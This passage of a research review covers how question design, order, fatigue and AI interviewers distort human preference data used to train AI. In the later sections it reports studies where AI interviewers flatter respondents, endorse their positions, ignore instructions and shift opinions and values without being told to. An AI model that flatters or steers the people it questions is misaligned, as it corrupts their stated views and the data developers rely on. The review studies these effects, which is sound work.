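The preference changes ranged from dropping every feature except the most important one to adopting entirely new weights. The toothache example shows why a late change is so damaging. Suppose the program assigns a 95% probability to the respondent being frank when she becomes cautious. It now needs six more cautious answers than frank ones to assign a 95% probability to her being cautious, which takes about 13 questions on average. It may not ask them, because the posterior is already narrow and another question about directness has a low expected information gain. The program will turn to other features first, whereas random questions would return to directness by chance.

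Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving recent ones more weight. But Danaf and colleagues found that leaving out answers biases the estimates if those answers helped to choose later questions. A researcher can avoid this bias by starting with random practice questions and not using the answers to choose later questions or estimate partworths.

A respondent who uses a decision tree applies a series of if-then rules. For example, she might accept any reply that takes less than a minute to read and reject anything longer. A linear model has to lower a reply's score by the same amount for every extra second, so it will predict that she prefers a 20-second reply to a 50-second one, although she doesn't care. This is model misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters describes how she decides. Better questions can only help the program find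 the linear model that fits her best. Keswani and colleagues propose letting the model include interactions or trees, but this makes it harder to choose questions efficiently.

One noise condition adds randomness to the respondent's answers, and the other adds it to her weights. Let w be her weights and x the difference between two replies' features. In the first condition, she picks the first reply when w·x + e > 0, where the random error e has the same spread for every pair. A program can overcome this noise by choosing replies that differ more. In the second condition, she picks the first reply when (w + v)·x > 0, where v is a new random draw for each question. Doubling x now doubles the noise along with the signal, so choosing replies that differ more doesn't help. This may be why BALD coped well with errors in the answers but not with varying weights, the closest of these conditions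 to a constructed preference.

The simulations show what could go wrong but don't measure how often it does. An abrupt switch to unrelated weights is much more drastic than anything in the kidney studies, where models of the same person from different sessions still agreed on about 80% of pairs. Keswani and colleagues did not test the adaptive rules on people. They expect adaptive selection to recover from a change of preferences if it can ask enough further questions.

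### What an unstable preference is still worth

A preference that varies can still be worth measuring. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably use for training. They object that the percentage doesn't show why the answers vary.

Suppose the respondent chooses the direct reply 95% of the time when she is in pain and 55% of the time when she is curious. If both situations are equally common, her average is 75%. An assistant that can tell the situations apart should treat them differently, so the researcher needs to measure her preference in each. If the assistant can't tell them apart, the average is a sensible basis for a default reply, as long as the study included the two situations in the same proportions as real use. But if she chose the direct reply 95% of the time when it appeared first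 and 55% when it appeared second, the average would be the same, and the assistant should ignore the difference.

Non-attitudes are a bigger problem for estimates of what the public wants. If only 30% of people have a view and 80% of them favour warnings, while everyone else answers at random, a survey will find 59% in favour. The developer will see a fairly evenly divided public, when most people have no opinion and those who do largely agree.

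How much stability a developer needs depends on the decision. Boerstler and colleagues think a single session is adequate when 80% to 90% stability is enough, but not for difficult choices with serious consequences, such as who receives a kidney. The outcome matters to the patients even if the person choosing between them is indifferent. By the same reasoning, one session may be enough to set an assistant's tone, but researchers should ask people again on another day before relying on their judgements about when the assistant should state a drug dose.

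## How wording, order and fatigue change the answers

Even a respondent who knows what she wants may answer differently because of how a question is worded, which reply comes first, or how many questions she has already answered. If the questions come in random order, these effects tend to be about equal for every feature and every group of respondents. An adaptive program chooses the questions, and sometimes the wording, based on each respondent's earlier answers, so the effects can differ between features and between people.

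### Changing the question to suit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers fit the assumptions of a response model. Participants first learned how to score a delivery vehicle moving on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and got 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then saw pairs of short paths and chose one path from each pair.

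These rules don't specify how to compare unfinished paths. A person could prefer the path that has collected more points so far ("partial return") or the one that departs less from the best possible moves ("regret"). A detour to pick up a coin can therefore make a path better by partial return but worse by regret.

The researchers tried three interventions. The first displayed each path's partial return or regret, without telling participants to use it. The second taught participants to calculate one of the two and let them practise. The third changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In one follow-up experiment, participants judged paths in a new game after their training. In another, they judged paths with tunnels that led to random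 places, so the researchers had to distinguish regret from a third standard, the change in expected return, which also counts luck.

| Intervention | Intended standard | People (intervention/control) | Answers moved toward it | Learned scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes | Better |
| Displaying the number | Regret | 43/42 | Yes | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | Worse |
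| Training | Regret | 10/10 | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10/10 | No | Better |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9/9 | Yes, slightly | Better |
| Rewording | Regret | 9/9 | Not significantly | Better |
| Rewording, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10/10 | Not significantly | Better |
| Rewording, with tunnels | Regret | 10/10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

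The last column shows whether a program that assumed the intended standard learned the scoring rule better from these answers than from the control group's. Showing people the numbers and training them both had clear effects on their answers. The evidence that rewording had an effect is weaker, because each group had only nine or ten people and the significance tests compared individual answers, even though answers from the same person are not independent.

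Rewording can also have an unintended effect. In the game with tunnels, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was supposed to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, but it significantly moved their answers toward regret.

### Better learning or circular data

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this kind of influence helps a program learn what people value. The program has to assume some rule by which people turn values into choices, and if the rule is wrong, it will misinterpret the choices. Developers usually look for a more realistic rule, but that may be hard to compute with, so it can be easier to get people to follow a convenient one. The researchers stress that they want to change how people express their values, not the values themselves. A vague question such as "Which do you prefer?" is also a problem, because it leaves each respondent to choose a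 standard.

The objection is that the answers then reflect the model's assumptions. Suppose a researcher trains raters to give each reply to the toothache question points for directness and for a warning, and to pick the reply with the higher total. Their choices will fit the additive model very well. But some raters may have wanted a warning only when the reply says how many tablets to take, and learned in training to ignore that condition, so the good fit is no longer evidence that people's preferences are additive.

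In the vehicle experiments, the researchers could check whether the program had learned the right values because they had taught participants the scoring rule. Researchers have no such rule to check against when they ask what a respondent wants from an AI. The table also shows that a better fit doesn't always mean better learning. Training people to use partial return made their answers fit better but made the learned rule worse. Training them to use regret before a new game improved the learned rule but not the fit.

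An adaptive program makes circular data harder to notice. Its estimates become certain sooner when answers follow its response model, so raters trained to follow the model would also seem to need fewer questions. If a language model words each question, as in OPEN and GUIDE, respondents don't all get the same wording. Suppose a phrase such as "to be on the safe side" raises the value of a warning by 1. A respondent with partworths of 2 for directness and 1 for the warning would then choose the direct reply without a warning 50% of the time instead of 73%. Showing everyone the phrase would bias all the estimates in the same direction, but showing it only to people who seem worried would create a difference between them and everyone else. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave everyone in a group the same question, so their results don't show how large such differences would be.

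### The advantage of being listed first

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had 14,239 people in seven countries choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

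People chose the first-listed proposal 55.8% of the time, 11.6 percentage points more often than the second. They were 12 points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation, and the other two features each made a difference of about 3 points. Being listed first therefore mattered about as much as the most important feature of the proposals.

This did not bias the feature estimates, because each version of each feature appeared equally often in first and second place. Suppose 60% of people would choose a reply with a warning if position had no effect. With a position effect the size Lundgren and Tallberg found, the logit model predicts that about 65% would choose it when it comes first and 54% when it comes second. The average is just under 60%. If the reply with the warning always came first, the researcher would report about 65%.

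Position matters more in an adaptive questionnaire because the program tends to select pairs that are close. In the same model, being listed first raises a reply's chance of being chosen from 50% to 56% in an evenly matched pair, but only from 95% to 96% in a lopsided one. A program can also accidentally link position to content, for example by always listing the current favourite first.

This could mislead a developer in the toothache example, where the program stops once one kind of answer leads by three. If the direct reply always comes first, a respondent who has no preference and picks the first reply 55.8% of the time has a 67% chance of being classified as frank. Shuffling the replies would lower this to 50%, so the errors would cancel out across many respondents, but each person's classification would still be wrong. A fixed list of nine such questions has almost the same problem,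 since 64% of these respondents would pick the direct reply in at least five. Shuffling therefore matters in both kinds of questionnaire, but a program that orders replies by its own predictions can undo the balance by accident.

The position of information within a reply can also affect which reply people choose. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked people's mouse movements while they compared AI replies, and found that they tended to skip the later part of a reply, especially in the one they rejected. If the toothache reply ends with the warning, a respondent may reject the reply before reading it. An adaptive program could then infer that she doesn't care about warnings and stop asking about them.

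### Screen layout and the models trained on the labels

Kaufmann's survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback treats such effects as a source of bad labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) measured how much these effects carry over into a trained model. They randomly assigned 917 people in the United States to one of five versions of a task in which they marked tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. In each version, three people judged each of the same 3,000 tweets.

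| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

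People marked the fewest tweets when both questions were on one screen. Some may have ticked one box and moved on, or thought harder about the difference between the two categories, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. Annotators who went through all their tweets twice, once for each question, marked fewer as offensive if the question about offensiveness came second. Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue but did not test for it.

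They then trained a separate copy of BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each layout, and tested every copy on labels from all five. For offensive language, the copy trained on one-screen labels was the least accurate, at 77.2% compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. Its predictions also agreed less with those of the other copies, scoring 0.68 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The other copies scored 0.86 to 0.90 with one another. For hate speech, no layout stood out in this way. Kern and colleagues found no clearly best layout and recommend mixing several.

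Judging tweets and stating how an AI should behave are different tasks, but both ask for opinions, and wording and order tend to affect opinions more than reports of facts. Kern and colleagues also cite surveys in which people gave incorrect answers to make the questionnaire shorter. Adaptive questionnaires may encourage this, because consistent answers can end them early. In the toothache example, a respondent who always picks the direct reply finishes after three questions instead of the usual six or so. No one has tested whether respondents notice this and take advantage of it.

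### What the previous question leaves behind

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* that one item can change the answer to the next. In three crowdsourced datasets, annotators who had just given a label were sometimes more likely and sometimes less likely to give it again, and a poor item could raise or lower the next one's rating. Kaufmann and colleagues write that order can also matter over a longer stretch, because people get better at the task, develop their preferences as they answer, use earlier items as anchors, and vary their effort.

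People's answers about the proposals for regulating AI changed within nine questions. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about the workplace, policing and warfare in random order and compared answers to the first, second and third topic. The preference for government rules over rules written by firms was 4.0 points stronger for the second topic than for the first, and 2.9 points stronger for the third. It averaged only about 3 points over the whole survey, so people must have had almost no such preference at the start. The preference for international rules was 2.8 points stronger for the third topic than for the first, while the preference for safety didn't change significantly. A survey with only one topic would probably have found that people cared about little besides safety.

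Presenting items in random order limits the damage when a person's answers drift over time, though it doesn't prevent the drift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether passages from research papers were annoying, with some passages secretly repeated. One annotator called 5.6% of the passages from 2026 annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on a different day. Because the passages came in random order, this drift raised the figures for every type of passage alike, so comparisons between types were more reliable than the percentages themselves.

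Adaptive order removes this protection. If a program asks about directness early and warnings late, any drift will affect the answers about warnings more. The order also differs between respondents because it depends on their earlier answers.

The selection rule still cancels out of the likelihood, but the terms for the answers do not. If the first question affects the second answer, the probability of that answer is not P(y₂ | x₂, w) but

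P(y₂ | x₂, x₁, y₁, w).

If an analyst's response model leaves out the first question and its answer, x₁ and y₁, the model is wrong even when the data include every answer. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) includes formal tests for the effects of the previous pair of options, position and fatigue. The tests compare the real data with data in which a computer has redrawn the options' features at random. This works because the researcher originally assigned those features at random, which an adaptive program does not do.

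### Tired respondents and close choices

People can often answer more questions than researchers ask. A typical conjoint experiment has 5 to 10 choices per person. In one experiment, almost 5,000 online survey workers each made 30 choices between hypothetical presidential candidates. A candidate's party shifted the choice by 26 percentage points in the first pair, 24 in the second and 23 in the thirtieth. If fatigue had made people careless, the effect should have shrunk much more. But people may tire sooner when comparing long AI replies, because the subject of this experiment was familiar, many of the workers had long experience with surveys, and a short table of facts takes less effort to read than two long replies.

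Some people's answers can also get worse while the average stays stable. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) discusses data in which annotators labelled 200 images each, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Another improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The researchers picked these annotators because their accuracy changed in distinct ways, so the examples don't show how common such changes are.

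Repetitive answers may also be a sign of fatigue. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through seven batches of text. On average, they gave the same label about 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row at the start and 1.7 to 1.9 times by the last two batches. The increase was clear for two of the three. Agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the same late batches, so carelessness is a plausible explanation, but three people are too few to generalise from.

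An adaptive questionnaire is usually shorter, which should reduce fatigue, but its questions may be harder because it often selects close comparisons. Close choices were the least stable in the kidney studies, and a small test with AI replies suggests that slight preferences are also unreliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged some pairs of replies again after three days and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices first marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on those marked "much better".

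None of these studies tested whether a series of close choices tires people faster than a random mix of questions. It seems likely, but a question can be informative without being hard. In the robot experiments by Bıyık and colleagues, people found questions chosen by information gain easier than those chosen by volume removal.

Suppose respondents do tire, and fatigue doubles the noise in one respondent's answers in the toothache example. This has the same effect as halving her partworths, so the choice between a direct reply and a warning yields 0.04 bits of information instead of 0.16. A program that doesn't account for fatigue will still multiply the odds by 2.7 after each answer, when it should multiply them by only 1.6. After a lead of three answers, it will stop because it calculates a probability of 95%, but the correct figure is 82%.

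### Raters under strain

Fatigue mostly adds noise, but a rater's condition could also push answers in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under prolonged strain, such as from reading about abuse or self-harm all day, might come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and delay practical advice.

This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk collected no data from raters. Evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers decide whether posts break a platform's rules. It is unknown how often people who compare AI replies work in similar conditions, or whether those conditions change their choices.

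The paper's calculation shows how the effect, if it exists, would change a reward model. If a fraction f of the answers comes from strained raters, who are δ more likely to choose a comforting reply, the overall share choosing that reply rises by fδ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the share rises by 3 points, such as from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits the new share exactly will widen the gap between the two replies' rewards by 0.12.

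Training the AI can magnify this. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the AI's original behaviour. With a λ of 0.1, the odds more than triple. Collecting more answers from the same workforce would not help, because f and δ would stay the same. If raters who share a workplace also tend to answer alike, their answers contain less information than those of independent raters. With groups of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones. All these values are illustrative, and nobody has measured f or δ for raters of AI replies.

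Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan a pilot study, which would give 200 prompts to one open model at three stages of its training and compare the replies. It would test whether a computer can measure the comforting style reliably. Even if the model showed that style, researchers would still need raters' work histories or a controlled experiment to test whether strained raters caused it.

Adaptive selection could concentrate the strain on certain people. If a respondent's answers leave it unclear how she wants an assistant to talk about self-harm, the program will keep selecting questions about self-harm. People with mixed feelings about the subject would then read the most about it. This inference depends on an untested hypothesis, but a developer has reason to limit such questions for the respondents' sake anyway.

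### Features that seem important because the program keeps asking

A questionnaire also affects what people pay attention to. Fu and Li (2024), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, argue that conjoint experiments tend to exaggerate the effects of the features they include. In their model, a person's judgement of an option is a weighted sum of its features, and the weights of the features they consider add up to 1. Suppose someone normally gives four features of a reply equal weights of 0.25. If an experiment mentions only two of them and she ignores the rest, those two each get a weight of 0.5 and seem to matter twice as much as they normally do.

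Fu and Li used this model to predict, among other things, that a feature's effect should shrink, or even reverse, as the experiment shows more features. Existing conjoint data and their own experiments supported their predictions. They also mention research in which voters punished corrupt politicians in a survey experiment but did nothing when given the same information about their own mayor. Voters may have had other reasons for not acting, so this comparison is weaker evidence about attention.

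An adaptive program might exaggerate a feature's importance further by asking about it repeatedly. Suppose a frank respondent starts by valuing directness at 2 and a warning at 1, and each question about warnings raises the warning's value by 0.2. After five such questions, she values both equally. Her choices between them are then unpredictable, so the program's estimate may remain uncertain and lead it to ask about warnings again. A random questionnaire with two questions about warnings among the first five would have raised the warning's value only to 1.4.

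This feedback loop is an inference, because Fu and Li's experiments did not use adaptive questions. Their test varied how many features people saw, not how often the questions focused on one feature. The results on proposals for regulating AI are only loosely relevant. Repeated questions were associated with stronger preferences for government and international rules, but not for safety, even though people saw all three features equally often.

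### Starting from the respondent's own design

In the commercial conjoint interview, the reply the respondent builds first could anchor her later judgments. She may judge each variant by how far it departs from that reply, and reject changes she would have accepted in a reply written by someone else.

The main problem is that she chose the starting point herself. If she built a direct reply and later accepts mostly direct ones, she may like directness or may be sticking to her first choice, and both explanations predict the same answers. If she had no view about tone, picked a plain one at random and then favoured plain replies out of consistency, the analyst would record a preference that came from a random choice. The selection of variants is a smaller problem. In the toothache version, with two or three of the five features changed, about half of the possible variants (16 of 30) keep the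 level of directness she chose.

The studies comparing this interview with standard questionnaires tested how well each predicted choices. They didn't vary the starting point, so they can't show how much the first design influenced the rest of the interview. The interview predicted real purchases well, which suggests that anchoring doesn't ruin the estimates for consumer products, which buyers often have experience with. That result is less reassuring for questions about AI behaviour that respondents have never considered.

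### The same question in different contexts

When every respondent answers the same questions in the same order, context may distort everyone's answers, but it can't explain why two groups differ unless it affects them differently. When the order is random, each group gets the same mixture of contexts. An adaptive program chooses questions based on earlier answers, so frank and cautious respondents get different contexts.

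Suppose all respondents value a warning on advice about sleeping pills at 1. Those who gave cautious answers earlier have just judged several replies about overdoses, which temporarily raises that value for them to 1.5. The program asks everyone to choose between two replies about sleeping pills that differ only in the warning. Under the logit model, 82% of the cautious group and 73% of the others choose the reply with the warning. A developer might conclude that the two groups want different advice, even though the earlier questions caused the whole difference.

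The sizes in this example are invented. The experiments on layout and sequence show that context can change answers, but the context in those experiments did not depend on earlier answers. To measure the effect of that dependence, a researcher would have to give some respondents the question sequence the program chose for someone else, then compare their answers to the same final question with those of the other respondents.

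## How an AI interviewer can influence the respondent

When a language model conducts the interview, as in GATE, it writes each follow-up question during the conversation, so nobody checks the question for slanted wording before the respondent sees it, as a researcher could with questions written in advance. The model may also summarise the respondent's answers and show approval, which can affect what she says next. If the subject is AI behaviour, the interviewer may even be the system she is judging.

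### Leading follow-ups and slanted summaries

Suppose an AI interviewer asks the respondent how an assistant should answer the toothache question. She replies that she would want the number of tablets, and that a warning is fine if it's short. The interviewer could continue in either of these ways:

| | Neutral | Leading |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | "Could you say more about the warning?" | "Since an overdose can be fatal, what should the warning stress?" |
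| Summary | "You want the number, and a short warning would be fine." | "So safety comes first for you, and you want a warning." |
| Approval | "Thanks, that's clear." | "Good point, warnings really do protect people." |

The leading follow-up gives her a new reason to want a warning and presupposes that there should be one, whereas the neutral version lets her say she would rather not have one. Even then, the interviewer asks about only one of the two features she mentioned. An interviewer that always follows up on warnings will produce transcripts full of remarks about warnings, even if each question is open-ended.

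The slanted summary is harder to notice because the interviewer presents it as her own view. It describes something she would tolerate as something she wants. She may answer "yes, I suppose" out of politeness, or because it seems close enough. The transcript then shows her agreeing that safety comes first, and anyone categorizing the transcripts could count that as her stated priority.

A program that updates a posterior would make the same mistake. Suppose it starts by treating her as equally likely to be frank or cautious, and assumes that 90% of cautious respondents but only 10% of frank ones would agree with the summary. After she agrees, it calculates a 90% probability that she is cautious. If half of frank respondents actually agree to be polite, the correct probability is 64%. The opposite summary, that she mainly wants a direct answer, could have misled the program in the other direction.

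### How a real AI interviewer behaved

*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined how a language model interviews people when it has only short instructions. A voice interviewer built on GPT-4o asked 15 university students about their use of AI tools, and the researchers classified all 428 of its turns. A human researcher then asked the students what the interview had been like.

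The bot often endorsed what students told it. When one student suggested that companies might use AI to train new employees, it praised the student's examples and added that this "could definitely speed up learning processes". It then asked about downsides and agreed with those the student named. Praise for a good example encourages someone to keep talking, but when the bot agrees with a position, it appears to be giving its own view. An undecided student could easily take that as a reason to settle on the position.

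The bot also broke its instruction to ask one question at a time. Of the turns that contained a question, 29% contained several, and students frequently answered only the first. Only 5% of all turns asked for an example or more detail. These percentages are approximate, because the researchers settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate how often they had agreed. Still, a model that can't reliably ask one question at a time may also fail to follow an instruction to stay neutral.

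Students who felt that the bot was listening pointed to the turns in which it paraphrased their answers. Stock phrases such as "wow, that's interesting" made students feel that it wasn't. Paraphrasing therefore helps people trust the interviewer, but it can also change the meaning of what they said.

Five of the 15 students felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. But some also made less effort, and one felt no need to go deeper into every answer. Trust also depended on the setting. Several students brought up job interviews unprompted, and one thought that a company using an AI interviewer hadn't made time to sit down with applicants. Technical problems also caused the bot to interrupt people, leave long pauses and end one interview while the student was still engaged.

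The study had no comparison group with a human interviewer and did not measure opinions before and after the interviews, but one student said the bot had "spun its own, I guess, bias".

### Comparisons with human interviewers

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a chat interview with either a person or a small language model. The human interviewers had some training but were not experts. They and the model followed the same guide, which covered times when students had needed help with their studies.

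| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 21 |
| Median duration | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Average questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Average characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Average characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance of answers (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 | 0 |

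The AI interviewer collected 65% more text than the human interviewers in about the same time, mainly because it took 3 seconds to produce a question and they took 39. The differences in answer length and specificity could be due to chance, and the sample is too small to rule out a human advantage of up to 0.7 points in specificity. The comparison slightly favours the AI because the researchers discarded its four interviews from the first day, when it malfunctioned.

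Guven and colleagues did not measure whether the interviewers influenced students' opinions. In their guide, they told both kinds of interviewer to avoid leading questions, but they scored only the answers, so the results don't show how well either kind complied. The students were also describing their own experiences, and an interviewer probably has less room to influence those answers than answers about how an AI should behave.

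*AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier analysis of the same experiment, published in June, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. It also describes the software, which limits what the model can do. A researcher can have the software ask the main questions word for word and leave only the follow-ups to the model. Another setting lets the model reword a main question to include something the respondent said earlier. This makes the conversation smoother, but it also adds a summary of the respondent's earlier answer to a question that was supposed to be worded the same for everyone.

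In a much larger study, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, had an AI interview 571 people in Germany about migration, by voice or chat. They instructed it to take no position and not to steer anyone. Those who completed the interview rated it at least as highly as the ordinary survey that followed. But the study cannot show whether the interview changed people's views on migration, because everyone answered the survey's questions on the topic only after the interview, and there was no comparison group without one.

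### Opinions before and after a conversation

A direct test of leading questions would randomly assign respondents to neutral or leading follow-ups. The closest experiment varied the AI's stance instead. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain to rate feminism from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Three groups then talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded a short statement of their own views. Afterwards, everyone answered the question again.

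| Instructions to the AI | Shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Maintain that feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 points toward "not far enough" |
| Maintain that feminism has gone too far | 0.38 points toward "too far" |
| No stance | 0.37 points toward "not far enough" |

The last row is the most relevant to interviewing because the model shifted opinions without being told to take a side. But it did much more than ask questions. In 73% of the conversations without an assigned stance, it introduced facts or arguments that the participant hadn't mentioned, and in nearly all of them it recast the participant's point. An interviewer that did neither might have less influence. The control group also spent less time on the subject, so part of the shift could come from discussing it for ten minutes with anyone.

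Frantzi and colleagues also had a second language model look for sycophancy, which they defined as protecting the user's view from any real challenge. It found sycophancy in 98% of the conversations without an assigned stance. They found no link between sycophancy and opinion change, but the margin of error was about half a point either way, larger than the whole shift in that group, so sycophancy could still have an effect. Participants felt more in agreement with a sycophantic model and found it more persuasive, so a respondent's satisfaction with an interview is a poor guide to whether it influenced her.

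### Values before and after asking for advice

In a preregistered experiment, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026, *Deflecting the Value Compass*) gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas between personal interests and obligations to others, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner would rather stay. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

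Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models were instructed to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. A control group of 50 instead read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

The main measure was how much importance people gave to personal goals, such as success and independence, relative to social ones, such as security and care for others. Compared with the control group, participants shifted toward personal goals by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, on a scale based on ratings from 1 to 6. These shifts are 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant above roughly two-thirds of the group. Most of the change came from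 higher ratings for personal success and power, while ratings for concern for others hardly fell.

The shift had disappeared by the end of the third task, which took about six minutes. A new dilemma may have made people stop thinking about the previous one, so the experiment can't show how long the shift would have lasted otherwise. Part of the shift may also have come from extra time to think, because the second task took about four minutes longer with a conversation than with the fixed text. How favourably participants rated the model did not predict how far they shifted.

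Participants in this experiment were seeking advice, which limits how far the results apply to interviews. Every conversation opened with the participant asking the AI what to consider, so the AI's job was to supply considerations, whereas an interviewer should draw them out of the respondent. The questionnaire also measured general values, not opinions about AI. The experiment shows that a model can influence people even when its instructions forbid recommendations, but we can't use it to predict the size or direction of the effect in an interview about AI behaviour.

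Even a short-lived shift in a respondent's values matters for an adaptive questionnaire, because it collects all its answers during the session. Rahman and colleagues warn that values measured right after a person talks with a language model may partly reflect what the conversation brought to mind.

A model instructed to persuade can have a longer effect. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with such a model changed people's moral judgements for two weeks. Neutral chats had no effect, but they were about a different topic.

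### When the interviewer is the system being judged

Anthropic (2025) used its model Claude to interview 1,250 professionals about AI in their work, in a test of its tool Anthropic Interviewer. Claude drafted an interview plan, which human researchers reviewed and edited. It then held the interviews, which lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and helped to analyse the transcripts.

The instructions for the planning stage included Anthropic's hypotheses about each group of professionals. The hypotheses may help Claude ask relevant questions, but they could also lead it to ask questions that invite the expected answers. Anthropic could test for this effect by having Claude draft a second plan without the hypotheses and randomly assigning participants to one of the two plans.

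People's answers to the interviewer differed from how people use Claude. In the interviews, 65% described AI's main role as working with them and 35% as doing tasks for them. In Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, the figures were 47% and 49%. Anthropic suggests several explanations, including different samples, edits that people make after the chat ends, and self-reports that don't match behaviour. Participants may also have wanted to appear in control of their work, though the data can't show whether they did.

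The later study of 81,000 Claude users included the question, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" According to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, only 1% of respondents did not describe something. Because the question implies that respondents want something from AI, the 1% is a poor estimate of how many want nothing from it. Claude also classified the answers and, as Anthropic explains, picked out representative quotes. Claude could therefore overlook the same complaint both when choosing follow-up questions and when classifying the answers. Anthropic writes that the interviews help shape how it builds Claude, so such an omission could also affect later models.

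Respondents may also be reluctant to criticise an assistant that is interviewing them. Someone who finds Claude's warnings patronising might say so more gently to Claude than to another interviewer. One student in the study by Zhang and colleagues thanked the bot despite feeling awkward about it, so some social habits carry over to machines. A researcher could measure how these habits affect criticism by randomly assigning people to discuss an assistant either with that assistant or with a different interviewer.

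### The case for AI interviewers

Human interviewers influence people too. Respondents may hide an embarrassing opinion from a person, and an interviewer may get tired or show impatience. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a review of voice interviewers, cites years of research suggesting that people can be more candid about sensitive topics when no human is asking. Three of its four authors work for a company in the field, but the research they cite is older than the company's product.

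The same review suggests this advantage may depend on the interviewer's manner. In one study it cites, people disclosed more to a more conversational chatbot, but their answers also showed slightly more social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Making an AI interviewer friendlier could therefore bring back some of the wish to please that using an AI was supposed to remove.

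The AI interviewer's patience is a clearer benefit. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a student who spoke English as a second language liked that the bot didn't get confused. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), an AI interviewer asked people 123 questions over about 30 minutes, and 86% of those who finished described the experience as neutral or positive, though this figure excludes anyone who hung up.

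Respondents may also find it easier to decline a question from a machine. Guven and colleagues give this as one possible reason why students skipped questions only with the AI interviewer, although the AI also asked far more questions. In a study of preferences, a skipped question can be more useful than an opinion the respondent made up to be polite.

An AI interviewer can also give every respondent the same instructions and patience, but only while the model stays the same. When Wuttke and colleagues tried replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 before their study, the same prompt produced unfocused interviews with too many follow-ups, so they kept GPT-4o. A company that updates its model halfway through a study could change the interviewer without the researcher noticing. Guven and colleagues avoided this risk by running a model on their own computers.

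Wuttke and colleagues point out that a survey's list of fixed answers can put ideas into respondents' heads, whereas an open interview question lets them start with their own. No one has yet tested whether an AI asks such questions more neutrally than a person. Guven and colleagues used both AI and human interviewers but did not measure opinions, while Frantzi and colleagues measured opinions but had no human interviewers.

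## Designing a study that does not steer its raters

Any question draws attention to something, so a researcher can't remove a questionnaire's influence completely, but she can limit it and measure what remains. Suppose she wants to know how people would like an assistant to answer the toothache question, and can ask each respondent for 24 judgements. Each judgement compares two replies that differ in up to five ways: directness, a warning about overdoses, a sympathetic tone, a link to the official leaflet, and a question about the user's other medicines. These attributes allow 32 possible replies.

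### Dividing up the 24 questions

| Questions | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Random pairs, different for each person | Simple averages for the population, and a start that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences |
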